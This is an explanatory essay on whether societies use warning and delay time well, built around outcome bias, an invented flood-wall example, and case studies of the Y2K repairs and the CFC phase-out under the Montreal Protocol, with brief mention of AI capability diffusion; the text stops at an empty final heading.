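# Do societies use the time that warnings and delays give them?

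## What is warning time, and how can anyone tell whether it was used?

Warning time is the interval between credible notice of a danger and its arrival. Forecasters see a hurricane a few days before it lands, while other dangers give years or decades of warning. In that time a government can pass laws and build defences, but it can also forget why it built them. Well-documented cases of warning time include the Y2K fault (many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900), the damage that industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer, the pandemics that health agencies expected before COVID-19, and British rearmament after the Munich Agreement of 1938. A newer and much smaller set of cases involves AI models that developers delayed or released in stages. People used the interval in very different ways, and in several cases experts still disagree about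 whether what they did helped.

Asteroid drills show how much warning time can vary for the same kind of danger. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes an April 2024 drill in which an invented asteroid had a significant chance of hitting the Earth in about 14 years. The previous drill, in 2022, allowed six months between discovery and impact, according to SpaceNews. Six months is enough time for little besides evacuation, but 14 years might be enough to build a spacecraft and push the asteroid off course.

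The word "credible" matters in the definition. Many participants in the 2024 drill wanted more information about the asteroid as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would pay to get it until the risk was more definite. If nobody will pay until the danger is nearly certain, the usable part of a 14-year warning is much shorter than 14 years.

Bought time is extra warning time that someone gains by a deliberate act, such as a treaty, a concession or a restriction. The act usually requires some sacrifice. For example, an island might close its ports when a new disease appears abroad, lose a season's tourism, and see its first case three months later than it otherwise would have. Those three months are bought time. Closing the ports may have been worthwhile if the island's hospitals use the time to train staff and find beds, but if they do nothing, the island gets the same epidemic three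 months later.

The same question arises in AI policy, because some restrictions on AI only delay the spread of a capability. As chips and training methods improve, it costs less to reach a given level of performance. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Restrictions on such a capability therefore weaken over time, so their value depends on what people do in the meantime. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the period between a dangerous AI capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and wants governments to use it to build defences. Nonproliferation means reducing risk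 by keeping a dangerous capability from spreading, while resilience means reducing risk by making society harder to hurt once the capability has spread.

### Why the outcome is a poor guide

What happened in the end is poor evidence of whether people used their time. If nothing bad happened, the preparations may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. Even when something bad did happen, preparations may have made it much less bad than it would have been.

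People judge decisions by their outcomes anyway, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. In the classic demonstration, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked undergraduates to rate other people's medical decisions and gambles. Their first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants then learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and all rated the decision to operate.

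Participants who heard that the decision had succeeded rated it 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, a large gap given that the decision-maker could not have known the outcome. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, although the margin of error is wide (0.21 to 1.08). An official inquiry with months of evidence ought to do better than people quickly rating a story about one patient, but voters thinking about next year's flood budget probably behave more like the participants.

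### Two towns and a wall

The problem arises even when everyone can do the arithmetic. In an invented example, two similar towns, Wallham and Plainham, sit on the same river, and forecasters warn both of a flood next spring. The existing banks hold back 2 metres of water. Wallham spends 5 million on a wall that holds back 3 metres, while Plainham spends nothing. Nobody knows how high the river will rise.

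| Height of the flood | Chance | Damage in Wallham | Damage in Plainham | Damage the wall prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 metres | 30% | 0 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 4 metres | 20% | 40 million | 60 million | 20 million |

Before the flood, Plainham's expected damage is 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 18 million, and Wallham's is 0.2 × 40 = 8 million. The wall therefore saves 10 million on average and costs 5 million, so Wallham is right to build it, although it has a 50% chance of preventing no damage.

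If the river stops at 2 metres, both towns stay dry and Wallham has spent 5 million on a wall that prevented nothing this time. Building it was still not a mistake, though the wall's opponents can point to dry Plainham to argue that it was. If the river reaches 4 metres, Wallham has 40 million of damage despite its wall, and the newspapers will mostly write about the damage.

In the 3-metre flood, the wall works as its builders hoped, which is obvious because Plainham floods. If Plainham had built a wall too, both towns would have stayed dry, and the only visible result would have been the cost of the walls. This is the preparation paradox, in which successful preparation removes the evidence that it was needed and so looks like waste. A flood at least leaves a mark on the wall that someone can measure, but an outbreak that doctors stop at ten cases leaves nothing to show how many people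 it would have reached.

Lallemant, Rabonza and colleagues (2022), in *Shedding light on avoided disasters*, distinguish four situations in which successful protection against disasters goes unseen, and all four could occur in Wallham. In a 4-metre flood, the wider disaster obscures the wall's benefit. In a 3-metre flood, the benefit goes unseen because the wall succeeds, and in a 2-metre flood, because of luck. Before the flood comes, the wall is untested. They advise judging protection by the whole range of things that might have happened, which for Wallham means using the 10 million rather than what the river did that spring.

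A similar phrase, "the paradox of preparedness", has a different meaning in the business literature. In *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, the marketing professor George Day and the consultant Roger Dennis use it for organisations that receive a credible warning of uncertain timing and do nothing, which is Plainham's failing. The preparation paradox, which is Wallham's difficulty, begins only after somebody has acted.

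### Four tests

Since the outcome settles so little, a claim that people used or wasted their time has to rest on something else. Four questions cover most of it:

1. What was in place on the day that would otherwise have been missing?
2. Did it still work?
3. Did an opponent gain more from the same delay?
4. What comparison supports the claim: which country, firm or period did less, and how did it fare?

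Productive use means that when the danger arrives, a society has protection it would not have had without the warning or delay. Committees and unspent budgets are not protection, and a plan counts only as far as people can act on it when the danger arrives. Work that would have happened anyway does not count either, so if Wallham would have rebuilt its banks that year without the forecast, the rebuilding was not productive use. The protection does not have to prevent any harm, so Wallham used its time productively even if the river stops at 2 metres.

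Protection also decays. Concrete cracks, medical supplies expire, and the people who knew how to run the system retire. A longer warning leaves more time for this, so a defence that passes inspection in year three may be gone before the hazard arrives in year fourteen. NASA listed the problem among the gaps that its 2024 drill exposed, noting that budget cycles, warning fatigue, and changes of political leadership and staff would make it hard to keep up the effort for 14 years. A two-day exercise cannot show that the effort would have lapsed, but many of the participants came from the agencies that would have to sustain it.

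Relative gain is what one side gained from a delay minus what its opponent gained from the same delay. The towns building a wall against a river can ignore the second amount, because a river gains nothing from a delay. But a hostile state or a criminal gang can use a delay just as well as its intended victim can. If a year's postponement lets one country add ten units of strength and lets its rival add fifteen, the first country's relative gain is minus five, even though it grew stronger. The subtraction requires a common unit, and finding one is often the hardest part, because what helps a defender may be unlike what helps an attacker.

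The comparison remains, and the other answers largely depend on it. Saying that something "would otherwise have been missing" is a claim about a counterfactual, which PreventionWeb's *Counterfactual analysis* defines as what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can observe that directly. Judging bought time requires two such claims, one about when the danger would have arrived without the delay and another about what people would have had ready by then.

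The best available substitute is usually a neighbour like Plainham, which faced the same danger and did less about it. This comparison can mislead, because the neighbour may have prepared less only because it had less to lose, in which case its escape from harm is weak evidence about anyone else. It may also have benefited from work that others paid for.

Outcomes can also be compared with those of an earlier period. UNDRR, the UN's disaster-risk office, cites a Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research study of 1,729 European floods, which found that adaptation since 1950 had cut economic losses by 63% and deaths by 52%. Such a comparison has to remove the effects of everything else that changed over the decades, including the number of people living beside rivers.

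Where no neighbour or period offers a usable comparison, researchers can model one. In *Learning From Success, Not Catastrophe* (2022), a team mostly from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied schools in Nepal's Kathmandu Valley that engineers had strengthened before the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of 2015. None of the strengthened schools collapsed. For each of the 70 schools it had data on, the team used the estimated shaking at the site to calculate the chance that the building would have collapsed without strengthening. It multiplied that chance by the number of people inside on a school day, and then by 20%, the share of occupants it assumed a collapse would kill. The total was 25 deaths without the strengthening and none with it.

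The figure of 25 deaths is uncertain, and it rose to 68 when the team used a different map of the shaking. It also assumes a school day, but the earthquake struck on a Saturday, when the schools were largely empty. The average school in the group held 134 people, so 25 deaths amount to roughly one collapsed building out of 70. The survival of all 70 buildings is therefore weaker evidence for the programme than it sounds, and most of the case for it depends on engineering estimates of how such buildings fail.

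The team's other calculation does not depend on the earthquake having struck on a Saturday. The team simulated 100,000 years of earthquakes, allowing for the fact that Nepalese schools are open for only about 15% of the hours in a year, and estimated the effect of strengthening all 5,029 schools in its database. In the simulation, average deaths fell from 13 a year to one. This is the same kind of calculation as Wallham's 10 million, and it also depends on somebody having estimated the dangers correctly.

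For a rare earthquake, a model may be the only comparison available. The Y2K problem reached many countries at the same moment, after they had prepared to very different degrees, so their results can be compared. The argument over whether the Y2K repairs prevented anything is largely about which countries make a fair comparison.

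## Did the Y2K repairs prevent widespread computer failures?

The repairs very probably prevented serious failures in large systems that calculate with dates, such as those that pay pensions and collect taxes. Whether they justified all the money governments and firms spent is much less clear, since some of it went on checking equipment that would have worked anyway. Both judgements depend on indirect comparisons, because no country deliberately left its main tax or benefits computers unrepaired as a test.

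### The fault and its two repairs

Programmers began to store years as two digits in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was extremely expensive. They expected the problem to disappear as owners bought new machines and software, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. But many old programs stayed in use, and programmers kept using two-digit years in new ones.

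Suppose a pension office's program works out people's ages by subtracting the last two digits of their birth year from those of the current year. For a woman born in 1960, it correctly calculates 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but in 2000 it calculates 00 − 60 = −60. Depending on how the rest of the program is written, it might then reject her record, stop running, or drop the minus sign, treat her as 60 and start her pension 20 years early.

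The Y2K fault can appear whenever a program handles dates on both sides of a century boundary, so a program that schedules loan repayments could fail years before 2000. A National Academies study of how the US Air Force dealt with Y2K describes engineers in Uruguay who met the fault in the late 1960s. They wanted to predict a river's flow from records that began in 1890, but their database had only two digits for the year, so they had to invent a code to distinguish the centuries.

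One repair was to expand the year field to four digits. The calculation then became 2000 − 1960 = 40, which would stay correct until the year 9999. But programmers had to convert the stored data and every program that used it, and any other organisation that received the data had to be ready for the change. The National Academies consider this sharing of data the hardest part of Y2K, because repairing one system could break another that had worked until then.

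The other main repair, windowing, leaves the stored data unchanged and gives the program a rule for choosing the century. With a pivot year of 20, for example, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The table shows the age each version of the pension program would calculate for the woman born in 1960.

| Program | In 1999 | In 2000 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 39 | −60 | −40 |
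| Four-digit years | 39 | 40 | 60 |
| Windowed, with a pivot of 20 | 39 | 40 | −40 |

The windowed program fails in 2020 in the same way as the unrepaired one, because it reads 20 as 1920. Windowing delayed the failure by 20 years in this example, which helps only if somebody replaces the program within that time. The same Senate committee warned in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), of trouble as pivot years approached. It also warned about systems that exchange two-digit dates but use different pivots, so that one reads 25 as 1925 and the other as 2025. Most of the fixes outside the United States were cruder still. Organisations had turned their computers' clocks back and would have to make a permanent repair later.

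### How governments and firms organised the work

The warning time was long. A US federal standard of 1968 specified two-digit years, and its 1988 replacement strongly recommended four digits for data that agencies exchanged. Stuart Umpleby, a systems researcher at George Washington University, points out in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001) that owners could have made the repairs during ordinary upgrades. Most waited until the late 1990s, when they had to do all the repairs at once.

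The Air Force was fairly typical. Its computer specialists raised the problem at the Cheyenne Mountain command centre in late 1993, but in 1995 only three people at headquarters were working on it. One participant told the National Academies that they had felt like vacuum cleaner salesmen when they tried to interest their leaders.

Congress supplied much of the early pressure. A House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, then began giving federal agencies letter grades. The Department of Defense got a C− in September 1997. The Department of Energy later reported that the grades had caught its senior managers' attention.

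GAO also gave agencies a method. Its guide, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), divided the work into five phases:

1. Awareness: managers learn about the problem and take responsibility for it.
2. Assessment: staff list their systems and decide which ones matter most.
3. Renovation: programmers convert, replace or retire the faulty systems.
4. Validation: they test the results.
5. Implementation: the agency puts the repaired systems into use.

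Agencies had to repair the systems their main work depended on, but could leave marginal ones until later. The guide divided the phases into 52 processes, only two of which dealt with contingency plans for carrying on if a repair failed. A year later GAO issued a separate guide on contingency planning, because it no longer expected everyone to finish in time.

The share of critical systems ready for 2000 at the 24 main departments and agencies rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. These figures came from the agencies' own reports to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), so they may somewhat overstate progress. But OMB also published bad news. In 1997 it put four agencies in a bottom group for showing too little evidence of progress, and only 13 of the 24 met the government's March 1999 target for finishing.

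In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and made John Koskinen its chairman. The council could not repair private companies' computers, so it set up more than 25 working groups for industries such as electricity and banking, and these groups involved over 250 outside organisations. The government also let agencies rehire retired staff without cutting their pensions, because people who understood the old programs were hard to find.

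Many companies refused to say whether their products would work in 2000 because they feared lawsuits. A company that told customers its product would work might have to pay if it was wrong. The Y2K office of one Air Force wing could not get a yes or a no from its suppliers. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 therefore limited the liability of firms that shared information in good faith. Electricity companies then held regional conferences where they compared the faults they had found. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also made silence riskier for some firms. It had made clear that its anti-fraud rules covered what companies disclosed about Y2K, and it acted against brokers who failed to report their readiness.

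Most other countries started later. The British government set up Action 2000 in 1997 to press firms to check their systems. The United Nations held its first meeting of national Y2K coordinators in December 1998. Delegates came from about 120 countries, and Koskinen thought perhaps half of them did not know why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort, according to the Senate committee. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, funded by the World Bank, had opened that February to pass technical information between governments.

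### What it cost and what still failed

The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K. The federal government's share was between $8 billion and $9 billion. Other estimates of the American total range from $134 billion to $225 billion. Estimates for the world include $320 billion from the research firm IDC and $500 billion from a *Newsweek* journalist. Nobody had agreed on how to count, and many organisations assumed a cost of about a dollar for each line of code. The totals also include new computers that firms would have bought within a few years anyway.

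Umpleby reports that Y2K repairs generally cost an organisation less than 1% of its operating revenue, and that converting computers to handle the euro cost three to six times as much. Managers could often spend the money first and adjust their budgets afterwards, which made the work faster.

Some systems failed despite the repairs. The Department of Defense could not process data from one of its satellite intelligence systems after midnight Greenwich time, and it did not fully restore the system until 3 January. A system that warns airports of dangerous shifts in the wind stopped at eight American sites for about two hours, which GAO noted could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. Other failures were less serious. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900.

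The repairs also caused faults. In Milwaukee, new Y2K-compliant software introduced so many errors into the government pages of the telephone directory that the company agreed to reprint those pages. A Florida county sent 20,000 customers their utility bills a month late after its Y2K changes went wrong.

The true number of failures is unknown, because nobody had much reason to report one. Britain, Germany, Australia and 29 other countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had described many. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, told the Senate that many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment. But a failure that could be kept quiet cannot have been a disaster for the public. Of the known failures, 80% were classed as insignificant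 and 4% as causing significant interruptions, according to figures from a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000.

### The case for waiting until something broke

The quiet New Year was the preparation paradox on a very large scale, but a small danger would also have led to a quiet New Year. In *Y2K*, a blog post looking back after 25 years, the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that the danger was mostly small. He accepts that critical systems that needed correct dates had to be ready in advance, but thinks the best policy for almost everything else was "fix on failure", which means waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it. He had been on the board of a government organisation that mainly wrote reports, where the official advice went as far as checking the microwave ovens.

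Quiggin's main evidence is that schools, small businesses and whole countries did little or nothing to prepare and suffered no great harm. He deserves some credit for predicting this in 1999, when official travel advice was warning people away from Italy and Russia. He also points out that many programs were already handling 2000 dates in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would come before the new year, but no serious incidents occurred before then.

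Many large organisations had repaired their programs by 1999, so the calm that year is weaker evidence than it seems that the repairs were unnecessary. The small businesses provide better evidence, because some of them skipped an upgrade that other users of the same product had installed. The Senate committee collected several such cases from sources it considered reliable, though it could not verify each one. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice. A trucking firm in Portland that had not upgraded its accounting program lost access to its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings where nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrade.

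The best count comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. By mid-February 2000 its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from 872 senders. An official told GAO that most came from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their systems.

These cases show that the fault was real and that upgrades removed it. They also support Quiggin, because doing nothing usually caused modest harm that the owners could repair within days or weeks. But the harm was modest partly because others had repaired their systems in time. A clinic could correct the date on a bill and resend it because the computers at Medicare's contractors still worked. If those computers had failed too, the clinic would have had nowhere to send the corrected bill.

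Waiting to repair systems until they fail also works best when failures happen one at a time. Y2K threatened to cause failures everywhere in the same week, when every owner would have wanted the same programmers. Federal agencies were already struggling to find and keep skilled staff in 1998, although OMB later said that automated repair tools had removed the worry about a shortage. While a corner shop can write receipts by hand until a programmer is free, a benefits agency has too many payments to process that way.

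### Why Italy had so little trouble

Italy is the hardest case for the view that the repairs prevented widespread failures, because it had plenty of computers and its government started very late. The government appointed a Y2K coordinator only in late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. It held its first government-wide meeting in August or September 1999. Yet the failures reported to the Senate committee were problems such as broken court computers in Naples and Venice, and a system in Bari that erased the court's records for 1999.

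Defenders of the repairs often reply that other countries depended less on computers. This is plausible for much of the world, where there was less equipment to repair. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per head than the United States, and many argued that American systems were more numerous and more closely connected. But the Senate committee admitted that outsiders knew little about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were. Without that information, the argument does little to explain why an industrial country like Italy had few failures.

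There is better evidence that Italy's utilities had received help. When the Italian coordinator began calling them, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby thinks multinational companies had been working with the utilities for some time, and that nobody had told the government. He heard at the January 2000 conference that such companies had repaired their foreign sites early and then worked with the local suppliers they relied on. Shell, for example, ran technical training and shared information on vulnerable systems. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a solution found in one country often applied in many others.

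American embassies had heard much the same thing before the new year, which suggests that people did not make up this explanation afterwards to account for an awkward result. The embassies were gathering information to decide whether to evacuate American citizens, and in the autumn of 1999 the multinationals told them that local utilities were in good shape. By November the US government expected few significant disruptions and decided against evacuations, although it let embassy staff in Russia and Ukraine leave if they wished. The outcome agreed with what the companies had told the embassies.

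Late starters also copied early ones. Early starters had to find out which of their devices contained a date, and they published what they learned, so a utility that began in 1999 could go straight to the vulnerable equipment. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Part of its evidence came from the president of the American computer industry's trade association, who had an interest in praising the work. But this copying is plausible because the diagnostic tools and compliance lists were public.

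Russia is a poor example of a country that did nothing. In spring 1999, investigators learned that the systems monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine were not ready for 2000. American and European organisations then worked with local engineers to repair the essential equipment. Where the automatic controls of coal, oil and gas power stations had faults, staff ran the stations by hand. This prevented power cuts but hid faults that would have been evidence that the problem was real.

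Sceptics also cite South Korea. The Senate committee's list of problems there includes an apartment building without heat or hot water, trouble at an aluminium plant and a court summons dated 1900. These problems were local and fairly minor, which fits Quiggin's account. It would also fit the explanation that South Korean firms got repaired products from their suppliers, so the case does little to show which explanation is right.

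Repairs that others made therefore helped protect Italy, so its experience cannot show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs. It does suggest that once the United States and the multinationals had made their repairs, other countries could start late and spend less.

### How much was wasted

The clearest waste involved embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. After tests in the last quarter of 1999, the forecast fell to 0.001%. For a factory with 10,000 chips, the earlier forecasts meant 200 to 300 failures, and the new one meant most likely none.

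The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. For the chips, this seems right, since a factory owner who expected 200 failures had good reason to look for them. The lower forecast came too late to save much of the money. But much of the checking had little to do with any forecast. Staff at one Air Force base put traffic lights and a railway crossing on their inventory. Others told the National Academies that they felt obliged to do almost anything anyone suggested, because they feared legal blame if they left something out. Some said political pressure had made them look at everything instead of the things that mattered.

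Some of the spending had other benefits. Before Y2K the Department of Defense did not know how many critical systems it had, and during the repairs many organisations wrote down for the first time how their old programs worked. Companies that invested heavily in computing before 2000 were better placed to sell online afterwards, according to a 2006 article in *Management Science* that the National Academies cite. However, well-run companies may have been more likely both to invest and to succeed online.

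Nobody can say with confidence how much of the total spending was wasted, because that requires knowing which systems would have failed without repair, and hardly anyone studied the question afterwards. Quiggin complains that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits of the alternatives. The National Academies, though far more sympathetic to the repairs, also found surprisingly little analysis after January 2000, and thought the lack of disasters had discouraged it.

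## How was the time used between the first ozone warning and the end of CFC production?

Governments and firms used the time unevenly. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Within about four years, American firms took CFCs out of most spray cans. Governments and firms did very little between 1980 and 1986, and DuPont, the largest producer, stopped developing substitutes. Most of the protection for the ozone layer came after 1987, when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that set dates for cutting production. Industrial countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses at the start of 1996. Unlike Y2K, this case has decades of follow-up research, because scientists have kept measuring the ozone layer.

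### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more sunburn, skin cancer and crop damage. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, which made them safe to use in kitchens but also lets them last long enough to drift upwards. High in the stratosphere, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. It soon gives up that oxygen atom in another reaction and can start again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

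CFCs damage the ozone layer for decades after they are emitted because they break down slowly. CFC-11, which manufacturers used in foam, lasts about 50 years on average, and CFC-12, a common refrigerant, about 100. If a factory released 100 tonnes of each, roughly 37 tonnes of the CFC-11 and 61 tonnes of the CFC-12 would still be in the air after 50 years. Old foam and refrigerators also keep leaking CFCs for years after production stops.

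Moderate cuts therefore slow the build-up of chlorine but do not stop it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy, reports that officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 1986 that production would have to fall by 85% at once just to keep chlorine levels from rising. That figure implies that natural processes were removing only about 15 tonnes for every 100 that industry added, so halving production would still have left the total growing, by about 35 tonnes instead of 85.

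### Spray cans, 1974 to 1978

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, around a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, worked out what would happen to them and published the theory in *Nature* in 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

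DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and it joined other chemical companies in paying $3–5 million for academic research. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Its spokesmen warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

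Consumers moved faster than the federal government. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies soon did the same. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York made manufacturers label them. By the time federal agencies banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, much of the market for them had already disappeared. Simple substitutes helped, since manufacturers could use hydrocarbon gases such as butane or sell the same deodorant as a roll-on.

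Most European governments rejected the American approach, so their producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market as a result, a loss DuPont remembered when CFC regulation came up again.

The American ban delayed the growth in CFC emissions by less than a decade. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the CFC use that the ban had removed. During that delay, substitutes could have been developed for the uses where CFCs were harder to replace.

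### DuPont stops its research, 1980 to 1986

By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs, but all of them were either too toxic or too expensive. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed to extend regulation beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped set up a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal.

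The Alliance had little to do, because the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone and the Reagan administration disliked the EPA's plans. The science also seemed less alarming after Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped paying for its research on substitutes.

Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive who later became its chairman, blamed the market, writing that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company, says DuPont suspended its work on substitutes once Reagan took office because it knew that no pressure would follow. The two explanations overlap, because customers would buy an expensive substitute only if governments restricted the cheap original, and after 1980 restrictions looked unlikely.

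Stopping its research on substitutes was probably sensible for DuPont, but it wasted much of the time gained from the aerosol ban. When industry changed its position in 1986, it accepted that it could develop substitutes within about five years, roughly as long as DuPont's research had been idle. If DuPont had continued, customers might still have refused to buy the substitutes in 1985, but the slow parts of the work, such as testing for toxicity and designing new factories, would have been further along when governments wanted to act.

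In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley was thinning sharply every spring. The amount of ozone overhead is usually measured in Dobson units, and nobody had observed a value below 220 before 1979. NASA gives minimums of 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Scientists had expected a gradual decline, and at first they disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was the cause.

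DuPont changed its position before the question was settled. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used much the same models and assumptions as a 1985 international assessment, but added the renewed growth in CFC production. They found significant ozone losses under almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September, after the Alliance had announced its own change of policy, DuPont came out in favour of international limits, and it resumed its research on substitutes.

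### The treaty and its machinery, 1987 to 1996

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, shortly before scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole published strong evidence that chlorine was causing it. If the EPA was right that an 85% cut was needed to stop chlorine from building up, the cuts in the original treaty were too small. But the members had agreed on a way to change the dates for the cuts, and they used it twice in five years.

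| Meeting | What industrial countries had to do about CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze production and use in 1989, then halve them by the end of the 1990s |
| London, 1990 | Stop by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Stop by the start of 1996 |

Deadlines were easier to change than in most treaties. Members could vote to bring forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list, and the new date bound all of them without each parliament having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that countries had to ratify one by one.

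The members had to base these decisions on a review of the science at least every four years, and hundreds of scientists still write these reviews. The early ones had a large effect because the news kept getting worse. In March 1988, Heckert wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs altogether. INSEAD's *Industry CFC Replacement Strategies* (1993) describes this as a unilateral phase-out by the end of the 1990s.

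Separate technology panels, made up mostly of engineers from the companies that used the chemicals, reported which uses had a substitute, how well it worked and how soon firms could switch. This gave governments more reliable information than they could get from trade associations, which had an incentive to call their members' products irreplaceable. The panels are still at work. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), delegates in July 2026 were still discussing halon 1301, an ozone-destroying gas that puts out fires on aircraft.

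After the deadline, a country could have CFCs made for a use only if the members agreed that the use was essential. It had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and there had to be no acceptable alternative. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which needed a propellant that was safe to inhale. It lasted well beyond 1996, but the amounts were small, and countries had to request each extension.

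The trade measures dealt with the problem American producers had faced in the 1970s, when their foreign rivals kept making CFCs. Treaty members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, could not sell to them either. A country that stayed out to win customers would therefore have been shut out of most large markets.

Developing countries that used few CFCs got ten extra years, until 2010, to finish. They also wanted help with the expense, so in 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the additional cost of switching to substitutes. Several UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*. The fund still matters because many countries have yet to replace the later generations of refrigerants. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the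 next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

### Cleaning circuit boards without CFC-113

In electronics, a supposedly essential use of CFCs disappeared quickly. When a factory solders components to a circuit board, it first applies flux, which cleans the metal so the solder will stick. The flux leaves a residue that can corrode the board or cause electrical faults. Factories washed it off with CFC-113, which dissolved the residue, was not flammable and did not damage the plastic parts. Demand for CFC-113 was growing fast in the 1980s, and many manufacturers said that no substitute would work.

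American military specifications in effect required CFC-113 for cleaning military electronics, and many commercial factories followed the same specifications. A firm that found a better cleaner could not use it on a missile component.

In January 1988, four months after the treaty, the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm called Petroferm presented the first serious alternative to CFC-113, a cleaner made from terpenes, which are oils found in orange peel. The EPA, the Department of Defense and the electronics industry then organised a joint testing programme. They measured how clean CFC-113 left a standard circuit board, and any other method that did at least as well could pass. The military changed its specifications accordingly, so factories now had to show that their boards were clean rather than that they had used a particular chemical.

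Once the rule had changed, engineers found several alternatives to cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113. Some factories washed the boards with water and detergent. Others switched to fluxes that left so little residue that the boards didn't need washing. AT&T, the Canadian firm Northern Telecom and other large users formed an association in 1989 to share what they learned, including with factories in developing countries. Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC-113 by about the start of 1992, and reported that it had saved money because it no longer had to buy the solvent or dispose of it.

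The manufacturers had probably been honest when they said they had no substitute. CFC-113 was cheap and worked well, so hardly anyone had looked for one.

### Which came first, the regulation or the substitutes?

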